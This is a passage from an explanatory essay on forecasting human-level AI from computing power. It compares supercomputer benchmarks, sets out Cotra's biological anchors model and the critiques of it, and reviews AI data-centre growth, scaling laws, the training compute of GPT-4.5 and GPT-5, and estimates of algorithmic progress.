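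HPCG, short for High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, also solves a system of equations, but each equation involves at most 27 of the unknowns. The program starts with a guess and improves it in rounds. In a typical step, the processor fetches a number, does one multiplication and one addition with it, and moves on to the next. Memory speed therefore limits the score much more than arithmetic speed does.

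The mixed-precision test, HPL-MxP, is closer to Linpack but gives higher scores to machines with circuits that multiply blocks of low-precision numbers. The table combines the scores in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) with the mixed-precision results TOP500 published in June 2026. CHIE-4 belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank.

| Machine | Linpack (exaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as share of Linpack | Mixed precision (exaflop/s) | Gain over Linpack |
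|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 22.00 | 1.0% | 7.92 | 3.6 times |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 17.41 | 1.0% | 16.7 | 9.2 times |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 14.05 | 1.0% | 11.4 | 8.4 times |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 5.61 | 0.6% | 11.6 | 11.5 times |
| CHIE-4 | 0.135 | 3.76 | 2.8% | 3.3 | 24.4 times |

LineShine is 22 percent faster than El Capitan on Linpack and 26 percent faster on HPCG, but El Capitan is more than twice as fast in mixed precision. CHIE-4, which ranked 21st on Linpack in June, gains the most from low-precision numbers because most of the arithmetic circuitry in its Nvidia chips is built for them.

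Fugaku's positions in the four rankings diverged over time. In November 2021 it led all four, according to Fujitsu's *Japan's Fugaku Retains Title as World's Fastest Supercomputer for Fourth Consecutive Terms* (2021). Four years later, RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025) reported that it had dropped to seventh on Linpack and eighth in mixed precision but was still second on both HPCG and Graph500. More newer machines had overtaken it in arithmetic than in moving data. Frontier had three times Fugaku's Linpack speed but only about a seventh of Fugaku's TEPS in a 2025 table from Graph500.

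These differences are large enough to change a predicted parity date. LineShine's mixed-precision speed is 360 times its HPCG speed, a gap equal to 17 years of growth at the recent rate of 1.41 times a year. Summit's Linpack score passed Bostrom's upper threshold of 10^17 operations per second, but that threshold is still 4.5 times the best HPCG score.

### Which test resembles a brain?

For a simulation of simple neurons, HPCG is a much better guide than Linpack. CerebroSim, the human-scale simulation on LineShine, sustained 24 petaflop/s, close to the machine's HPCG score of 22. The two programs do different calculations, and a single match could be partly luck, but both do little arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory. Graph500 resembles another part of the simulation, delivering signals to scattered neurons, but doesn't include updating them.

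The brain is harder to match with a benchmark. HPCG measures the delay computers face in fetching data from a separate memory, but a synapse stores its strength in the same place it acts on the signal. Graph500 measures communication, which brains also do, but a brain can't search an arbitrary graph, and AI Impacts counted only signals between neurons, not activity inside them. It suggested treating its estimate as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain's connections and firing, so a machine that reaches the bound could still be too slow at everything else.

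The case for using Linpack is stronger for trained neural networks. A network stores what it has learned in weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a large, dense table of weights, which is the kind of arithmetic Linpack tests. NVIDIA likewise describes language models as structured and dense, in contrast to graphs, which are irregular. Frontier would be a better machine than Fugaku for training a language model, as their Linpack rankings suggest, even though Fugaku ranks higher on Graph500.

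Even so, Linpack requires far more precision than neural networks need. Mixed-precision Linpack is closer to what they do, although its final answer must still reach 64-bit accuracy. A reader of AI Impacts' page suggested that the brain, too, is closer to an 8-bit processor than a 64-bit one. John Gustafson, whose argument about larger problems undermined Végh's ceiling, objected to Linpack because it tests 64-bit arithmetic. While at Intel, he said that manufacturers had made this arithmetic so fast that it was "almost completely irrelevant" for predicting performance across all kinds of programs. He wanted them to compete on Graph500 so that they would work on communication instead.

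How closely a neural network resembles Linpack also depends on how many sets of inputs it processes at once. Suppose a layer has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, so it has 100 million weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 200 megabytes, and an H100 needs about 60 microseconds to fetch them from memory. Applying them to one set of inputs takes 200 million operations, or about 0.2 microseconds at the chip's full 16-bit speed. The chip then spends nearly all its time waiting for memory, as it would on HPCG. With about 300 sets of inputs, it can use each weight 300 times after fetching it once, and the arithmetic takes about as long as the fetching.

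Developers process many examples together during training, and companies that run language models also combine requests from many users. Those jobs can come close to the conditions of mixed-precision Linpack. A robot responding to one stream of sights and sounds, as a person does, can't combine requests this way. Its computer could pass a brain threshold on Linpack and still run a large network at around 1 percent of that speed.

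## Cotra's forecast from training compute

Moravec, Kurzweil and AI Impacts all compared a working machine with a working brain. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy instead modeled when someone could afford to train a system about as capable as a person. Because training produces the software, the date in her model depends on how much computation the training takes and what that computation costs.

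Strictly, Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander, who explained her model in *Biological Anchors* (2022), thought such AI would probably need to be about as smart as people. Cotra described her numbers as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share them widely, but the draft became one of the most discussed AI forecasts of the following years.

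### The anchors

The model still starts from an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. Cotra took Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s and raised it to 10^16, assuming that an artificial system would use computation somewhat less efficiently than a brain. The K computer reached 10^16 FLOP/s in 2011. A machine that fast could run the finished system but would take far too long to train it.

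To get from running to training, Cotra assumed that each of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, accounts for about 10 FLOP per second. A network running at 10^16 FLOP/s would then have 10^15 parameters, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Researchers had measured how the computation needed for training grows with the number of parameters. Extending their results to a network of this size gave:

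training compute = H × 10^30 FLOP

*H* depends on the "horizon", which is how long a system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A slot machine player gets feedback in a second, while the founder of a company may wait ten years. Cotra didn't know which horizon human-level work requires, so she used a short, a medium and a long one, each needing a thousand times more computation than the last. Even for the short horizon, a machine running at 10^16 FLOP/s would need about three million years to perform 10^30 FLOP. LineShine, which is more than 20,000 times as fast as Moravec's threshold, would need about 14,000 years.

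She also estimated the requirement in three other ways, starting with a human childhood. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds does 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what GPT-3 took. But children don't start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped their brains. Cotra therefore also estimated the computation done by every animal nervous system since the first ones appeared:

10^16 seconds × 10^20 animals × 10^5 FLOP/s each = 10^41 FLOP

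Cotra's evolution estimate treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes vastly outnumber all other animals. Finally, she treated the human genome as a network with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. A genome can't be tested until it has grown into an animal, so she gave this network a long horizon, which brought the total to about 10^33 FLOP. Alexander doubted that genome length measures anything relevant, since one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times longer than ours.

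Cotra called these estimates biological anchors and weighted them by how plausible she found them.

| Anchor | FLOP to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^33 | 30% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 percent. Epoch AI explains that Cotra kept the other 10 percent for the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

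### From FLOP to a date

The highest anchor is 10^17 times the lowest, but the model can still give a usable date because three trends narrow the gap between the computation needed and what AI companies can afford. Computation gets cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms reduce the amount of computation needed.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so training at the 10^33 level would have cost $10^16, or ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and algorithmic progress to halve the requirement every two to three years. If both halve every 2.5 years, each cuts the cost by a factor of 256 in 20 years:

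$10^16 / (256 × 256) = about $150 billion in 2040

The most expensive training run by 2020 had cost a little over $1 million. Cotra expected a $1 billion run by 2025 and spending to double every two years after that. At that rate, spending would reach about $180 billion in 2040, just enough to pay for the run.

Her full model gives a later median, 2052. It treats each anchor as a wide range, puts more than a third of the weight on requirements above 10^33, and limits spending to 1 percent of a country's GDP. The model's probability of transformative AI is 10 percent by 2031 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

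Alexander tested the model by changing several inputs at once. He gave more weight to the lifetime and evolution anchors, dropped the long horizon, cut the spending limit to a tenth, and assumed slower economic growth, a slower fall in the price of computation and faster improvement in algorithms. The median moved only to about 2065. Some of these changes brought the date forward and others pushed it back, so the result makes the model look less sensitive to its inputs than it is. Changing one input at a time would have shown more clearly which ones mattered.

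### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied with an imaginary dialogue between himself and several forecasters. He began with Moravec. In Yudkowsky's account, as *Biological Anchors* summarises it, Moravec estimated the brain's speed, predicted human-level AI by 2010 and was nearly right about when the hardware would arrive, but no such AI appeared.

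This simplifies Moravec, who by 1998 expected human-level machines only once the hardware had become cheap, but the argument doesn't depend on that detail. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI programs of the 1980s mostly had no long training phase, so Moravec had no way to know that he should count the computation used in training. Defenders of Cotra could say that she corrected his mistake by including it. But someone forecasting in 2020 could be just as unaware of whatever would use most of the computation in later AI, and replacing one biological quantity with another doesn't fix that.

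Yudkowsky mainly argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that matching the amounts gives no information about when machines will reach human-level cognition. He drew an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. We know enough about how cells and chips use energy to see that this comparison is useless. He thought comparing computation looked better only because we know so little about how brains or future AI systems turn computation into thought.

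The analogy is weaker than it looks, because AI systems had reliably improved with more computation, and nobody had found a similar relationship with watts. This supports forecasting from computation, but it doesn't imply that AI will need the same amount as a brain, a childhood or the whole of evolution.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a steady rate could represent algorithmic progress. At Cotra's rate, algorithms should have become only about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers using the methods of 2006 and 50 times as much computation should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. He thought this was plainly false, because the networks of 2006 stopped improving when researchers made them deeper. With new methods, researchers could do things that no affordable amount of computation would have made possible with the old ones.

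This made him expect AI sooner than Cotra did. If deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would take until the 2050s, researchers had three decades to find a method that needed less computation. He admitted that a new method could also need more, as deep learning had needed more than Moravec assumed. But he expected knowledge to reduce the computation required over time, from the amount used by evolution's brute-force search towards the much smaller amount a child needs to learn.

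His last argument was that Cotra's date, 32 years away, matched Platt's law, a half-serious rule in the field that every forecast puts human-level AI about 30 years away. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, fitted a line to a collection of past predictions and found that it didn't follow the law closely. After he excluded dates beyond 2100, though, the median prediction was 25 years ahead. The match between Cotra's date and the law is a reason to be suspicious of her inputs, but it can't show which of them is wrong.

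### Replies from Cotra's defenders

Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy, replied that hardware deserves the most attention because it has changed the most. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of AI researchers had grown by only a few. He also thought researchers tend to find new methods once they have enough computing power to experiment with them. On that view, paradigm shifts result partly from hardware growth, so they don't make the hardware trend useless for forecasting.

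Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that every algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, and that it gains little beyond that range. New algorithms often help mainly by extending the range. This explains why nobody could have built a modern language model with the methods of 2006, but also means that a single rate of algorithmic progress can't describe what happens at the frontier.

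Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped Cotra with the report and was engaged to her, offered data from chess. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With modern hardware, it could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost. Hardware therefore seems to have mattered more. But he added that algorithms mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could not reach it on any practical amount of hardware.

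The more basic defence was that Yudkowsky had misread the estimate's purpose. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was useful even though he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. He reasoned that if an expensive way of building AI becomes affordable in a certain year, someone will probably have built it by then, by that method or a cheaper one. The forecast is then a rough latest date, and it doesn't matter that the real system will use computation differently from a brain.

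Karnofsky's defence is a good answer if the expensive method works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would not be much more capable than the original. Language models have since far surpassed GPT-3, though partly through new methods of training and use. Karnofsky's defence also makes the forecast less ambitious. Cotra considered whether her dates were too late for the same reason, but decided to treat them as a rough central estimate.

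One reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* compared its model to climate models and argued that anyone who disagreed with an input could change it and keep the rest. This flexibility is the most durable part of Cotra's work. Later forecasters did change inputs this way, so we can see which ones moved the date.

### Nostalgebraist and Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model was mostly a complicated way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone will be able to afford the amount required by any of the anchors, even the one based on rerunning evolution.

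Cotra's forecast depends heavily on how far the price of computation falls. Cotra expected a dollar eventually to buy about 8.6 million times as much computation as in 2020, which gives a 78 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100 in the model. With the other inputs unchanged, the chance drops to 52 percent if the gain stops at 864 times, and to 34 percent if prices never improve.

Christiano replied, fairly, that a factor of several million is a very wide range to test, and that the change has much less effect on the forecast for the next 10 or 20 years. More than two fifths of the 78 percent remains even if hardware prices don't improve, so the model doesn't just restate Moore's law, but cheaper hardware accounts for the rest. Cotra's long-range probabilities therefore depend on a forecast of chip prices decades ahead, and such forecasts have a mixed record.

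Almost as an aside, nostalgebraist also questioned Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, and this turned out to be the more important criticism. Cotra had written, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and had based her estimate mainly on one study of programs that classify images.

### The growth rate that was wrong

By 2026, Cotra's original median seemed too late to most people who followed the subject. She had already moved it to 2040 in 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander asked how a model he considered right about so much had produced a date that seemed 20 years too late.

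Alexander's main evidence is a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the inputs to Tom Davidson's model against figures from Epoch AI. Davidson's model, published in 2023, extends Cotra's by adding AI systems that help with AI research and so speed up their own development. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox's comparison rests partly on projections, because Epoch AI's figures combined data for 2020 to 2025 with projections based on AI companies' plans. It was also designed to test Davidson's model, but Alexander applied the results to Cotra's, which shares most of the relevant inputs.

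Crox compares effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. In the table, the first figure for the models is calculated from the other two.

| Growth factor per year | Cotra's and Davidson's models | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Both models were close on spending and on the price of computation, which is impressive given how much AI companies have spent since 2020. They underestimated training compute partly because they left out the trend towards longer training runs. Most of their error came from their estimates of algorithmic progress.

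Alexander describes the distance the model has to cover as twelve orders of magnitude. The time needed at each rate is:

- 12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years
- 12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years

Starting in 2020, the slower rate reaches the required training compute in about 2042 and the faster one in about 2032. Neither date matches Cotra's 2052, because her trends slow down in later decades and this calculation keeps them constant, but the gap between the two dates shows the size of the error. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress cuts the wait from 21.6 years to about 13, which accounts for most of that gap.

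Cotra drew on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built yet, and because such a system might require separate advances in areas such as vision, language and movement.

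Using the study's own rate, a growth factor of about 1.7 a year, would have helped only a little, shortening the wait for twelve orders of magnitude to around 18 years. The larger problem was the choice of task, since matching AlexNet was easy by 2019. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. In Christiano's chess data, too, software mattered far more for reaching a new standard than for matching an old one.

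The model also understated the uncertainty in its trends. Cotra spread the uncertain anchors over 17 orders of magnitude but used single best guesses for the growth rates. As a result, the model put less than a 10 percent chance on dates as early as those that many forecasters had come to consider most likely by 2026. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that the final probabilities left out the uncertainty about growth rates, and that including it would make the range of dates much wider. Marius Hobbhahn, another reviewer, made a similar criticism and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected.

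### The requirement nobody has checked

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030, close to what many people in the field expected by then. Alexander thought this showed that the method was sound and that one bad input had made its result wrong. He added that the choice of anchor hardly matters, because the highest and lowest cancel out, and using only the medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same date.

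A user of the forum LessWrong argued in February 2026 that this gave Cotra credit for the easy part, since many people can extend trends in spending and chip prices. The hard part is estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, and data about growth cannot test that estimate. The user noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster who had praised the model, kept its structure but replaced the anchors with his own estimate of the computation needed.

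The reply also objected to averaging the anchors. Averaging works well when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors, because the errors partly cancel. It doesn't help if the methods have nothing to do with the quantity being estimated. The LessWrong critic's clearest example was the computation done by nematodes, and the critic thought that a process that included it should make readers doubt the other anchors too. David Roodman had raised a related concern in April 2020. His review of a draft, posted as *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, mainly criticized the draft's "ecumenical" approach.

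The nematode example is unfair to the evolution anchor as Cotra used it, since she gave it 10 percent of the weight and treated it as close to an upper limit. The criticism of averaging is harder to answer, because extreme anchors that happen to cancel out provide no evidence for the ones in the middle.

The agreement with current expectations that Alexander cited is also weak evidence. Forecasters in 2026 didn't know when human-level AI would arrive, and Cotra's model had influenced many of them, so a match with their opinions can't confirm it. Alexander also argued that the anchors fit AI's progress since 2020 and how far it still seemed to have to go, but he acknowledged that this judgment was subjective.

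He did try to narrow down the horizon with results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The systems had moved well beyond tasks that take people seconds, so he ruled out the anchor based on seconds. But METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, while Cotra's horizon is how long a system waits for feedback during training. A system trained mostly on quick feedback could still learn to do long tasks, so METR's results don't settle which horizon is right.

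Faster growth in effective compute makes the choice of anchor less important. The table shows when effective compute would pass each anchor if it grew at a constant rate from GPT-3's roughly 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | FLOP | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24 | 2022 | 2021 |
| Short horizon | 10^30 | 2033 | 2027 |
| Medium horizon, genome | 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
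| Long horizon | 10^36 | 2043 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about three years. This supports Alexander's argument that a wrong anchor need not ruin the forecast. But the later dates assume that growth continues until then. Reaching the evolution anchor by 2037 would take about five billion times GPT-3's training compute, even after accounting for better algorithms. No company could pay for that at anything like today's prices, so if the requirement is that high, growth will probably slow first and the date could move by decades.

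The LessWrong critic described another way the rate of growth could mislead. Alexander saw no change of paradigm since 2020, although he mentioned a jump in ability around 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computation while answering a question. The critic thought this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted, because it let models improve without the usual increase in training compute. One commenter defended Cotra, arguing that this extra computation soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. Either way, her model counts only training compute, and some of the recent progress came from other sources.

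The critic's claim that Cotra got the requirement seriously wrong also goes further than the evidence allows, because nobody can say what the right figure is without a human-level system. Only the human lifetime anchor has a clear result so far. Effective compute passed 10^24 FLOP in about 2021 without producing human-level AI, which counts against that anchor, but Cotra had given it only 5 percent of the weight. If the faster growth continues, effective compute will reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2027 and the medium-horizon and genome anchors in about 2030.

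## AI data centres and language models since 2019

Cotra, like earlier forecasters, assumed that machine ability would increase with computing power. The years since 2019 are the best test of this assumption so far, because AI companies have bought enormous amounts of hardware and researchers have measured what the resulting systems can do. Most of this hardware never appeared in the TOP500, so its growth has to be estimated from other records.

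### The growth of AI supercomputers

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked each candidate by hand. They included a machine if it had chips suited to AI and, when it began operating, at least 1 percent of the leading machine's performance. Performance here is the sum of the chips' advertised maximum speeds, so it corresponds to the TOP500's peak performance, not a measured score.

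The researchers then fitted trends to the 57 machines that had ranked among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they began operating.

| Quantity | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.5 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 |
| Power | 2.0 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 |

Most of the growth in performance came from larger budgets. Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and cost by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar improved only about 1.3 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, extra spending accounts for about 70 percent of the increase. Summit, the leading machine in 2019, cost about $200 million and could draw up to 13 megawatts. By March 2025, the company xAI had expanded its Colossus machine to 200,000 chips. Colossus was then 57 times as fast as Summit, but it cost an estimated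 $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. Energy efficiency improved at nearly the same rate as it had among the most efficient machines on the TOP500.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. This gap is less worrying because the performance of the machines in the dataset grew about as fast as the largest training runs required. The performance of the fastest company-owned machines grew by a factor of 3.0 a year, measured at whichever precision suited each machine best, and the largest training runs lasted 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying these two rates gives 4.2, which matches the yearly growth factor in the training compute of the largest AI models between 2018 and 2024.

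### The largest sites and the brain thresholds

Epoch AI now follows individual AI data centres through satellite images, building permits and company statements. Epoch AI expresses their capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total speed. One H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and about half that in 16-bit. For Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, this gives:

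1,475,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 = 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s

The table applies the same conversion to the five largest sites in late 2026, using Epoch AI's capacity and power figures. The power figures exclude cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50 percent.

| Site | Main user | H100 equivalents | Power | 8-bit FLOP/s | 16-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 2.9 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
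| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 2.0 × 10^21 | 1.0 × 10^21 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1.6 × 10^21 | 0.8 × 10^21 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | 1.5 × 10^21 | 0.8 × 10^21 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft and OpenAI | 769,000 | 636 MW | 1.5 × 10^21 | 0.8 × 10^21 |

The capacity of the largest site has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since August 2024. The estimate is based on only ten record-holding sites, and Epoch AI's simulations of the errors in its data gave rates from 2.3 to 5.1. Even so, Colossus 2 is ahead of the trend that Pilz and colleagues fitted, on which the leading machine would reach 10^21 FLOP/s in June 2027. The comparison slightly favours Colossus 2, because Pilz and colleagues counted single machines, while a data centre may split its chips among many jobs.

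In 16-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 exceeds every brain threshold from Moravec's 10^14 operations per second to Dettmers's 10^21. The TOP500 trend would not reach Dettmers's threshold until about 2045. Only the more detailed levels of the brain emulation roadmap, which begin at 10^22, require more computing power than Colossus 2 has. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the site has the computing power of 1.5 million brains, and a single H100 has the power of one.

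These are peak speeds in low-precision arithmetic, and a brain simulation would run far below them. But Colossus 2 exceeds Kurzweil's threshold for functional simulation by five orders of magnitude, too much for such a correction to close the gap. If speed were enough, a single H100 would already have matched human cognition. Training compute is not enough either. Running at 40 percent of its 8-bit peak, Colossus 2 could perform 10^24 FLOP, Cotra's figure for a human childhood, in about 14 minutes, but no known method could use that computation to produce an educated mind.

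### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its error, called the loss, is small when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually follow. A scaling law describes how the loss *L* falls as training compute *C* grows:

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

*L₀* is the error that remains however much compute developers use, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find *a* and *b* by training models of several sizes. If *b* is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute removes about 11 percent of the avoidable error, and halving that error takes about a million times as much compute. Developers can therefore predict improvement, but each further reduction of the same size takes more additional compute than the last.

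The law also depends on how developers divide the compute. Training takes an amount of compute roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any increase into parameters. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and text should grow together, so a developer with 100 times as much compute should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of his test models. His curve fitted the data from those models but was a poor guide to dividing compute in larger ones.

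Scaling laws predict loss rather than ability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked for a more direct link between compute and ability using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a system completes half the time. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same training methods, so compute is the main difference.

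On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation, and 95 percent after a correction for models that used their compute inefficiently. This is better evidence than a comparison of old and new models, which also differ in their methods. But it comes from only two families, the line flattened slightly at the top, and the researchers estimated many of the horizons from other tests instead of measuring them.

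### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

*Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a forum post, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 100 times that of GPT-3, and GPT-4.5's at about ten times that of GPT-4. GPT-3 took a few times 10^23 FLOP, so by these ratios GPT-4 took a few times 10^25 and GPT-4.5 a few times 10^26.

GPT-4.5 improved about as much as expected for its size. The newsletter article *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models and found GPT-4.5 on or above it. OpenAI was still disappointed with the model, according to Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* he says he believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

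OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains. Continuing the pattern of earlier releases would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-5 nevertheless led Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, and scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the cognition scale that Sarma and colleagues report. Ranking GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training compute would therefore have put them in the wrong order of capability.

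OpenAI managed this by starting with a smaller model and expanding post-training, in which developers train a model further on particular kinds of work. Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger totals, because post-training also needs more compute as it grows. Some compute had also moved outside the final training run. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, notes that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use more compute while they answer. Most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training finished models or running them, according to media reports that Epoch AI cites in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. GPT-5 therefore shows that the compute in the final training run has become a poor measure of what went into a model, not that ability has stopped depending on compute.

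### How fast do algorithms improve?

GPT-5 did more with less training compute because of algorithmic progress. Estimates of the usual rate of this progress vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers more than 200 model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed for a given quality of text prediction halved every eight to nine months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.5 to 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to 3. Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5 from METR's task lengths. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, cite an estimate of about 6 based on many different tests. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025. Over five years, training would become 243 times more efficient at a rate of 3 times a year and nearly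 800 million times more efficient at 60.

The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of AI, measured catch-up progress, or how little compute a developer needs to match an ability level that another has already reached. Developers who are catching up can copy methods that others found by expensive trial and error. The figure also includes gains from post-training, which the older estimates mostly leave out. Newer models may do well partly because their developers prepared them for the tests or because they use more compute on each answer. The high figure is therefore a poor guide to how soon developers will reach abilities that no system has yet.

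The statistical evidence is also weak. The most advanced companies tend to have both the most compute and the best methods, so it is hard to tell which improved a model. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data, which would make "algorithmic" the wrong word for it.

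In experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a small part of the efficiency gain that older estimates implied. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, removed its newer features one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most features cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the features and the earlier switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, cut it by a factor of 7.9, much less than the 21.7 the researchers got by multiplying the separate savings. The older estimates implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

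Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach one level of loss but 29 times less to reach a lower one. To see why the advantage can grow, suppose the avoidable loss falls as C^(−b₁) for the old network and as C^(−b₂) for the new one, with *b₂* larger than *b₁*. If *C* is the compute the old network uses, measured from the point where the two are equal, then:

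saving = C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

If *b₁*/*b₂* is 0.8, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by 10^0.2, or 1.6. When compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, as it has for notable models, the saving grows by a factor of 1.3 a year even if nobody invents anything. Someone who tracked the saving only by date would count this growth as algorithmic progress.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to the models of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between parameters and text contributed another 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long, because their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had thousands of times more. Other evidence supports its direction, though. Epoch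 AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the Transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and reports that improvements of this kind gave small models little benefit or even harmed them.

Forecasts of effective compute usually assume that the algorithmic gain grows at its own steady rate. If that gain depends on scale, a slowdown in hardware growth would slow the algorithmic gain too.

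### Was compute the driver or only a precondition?

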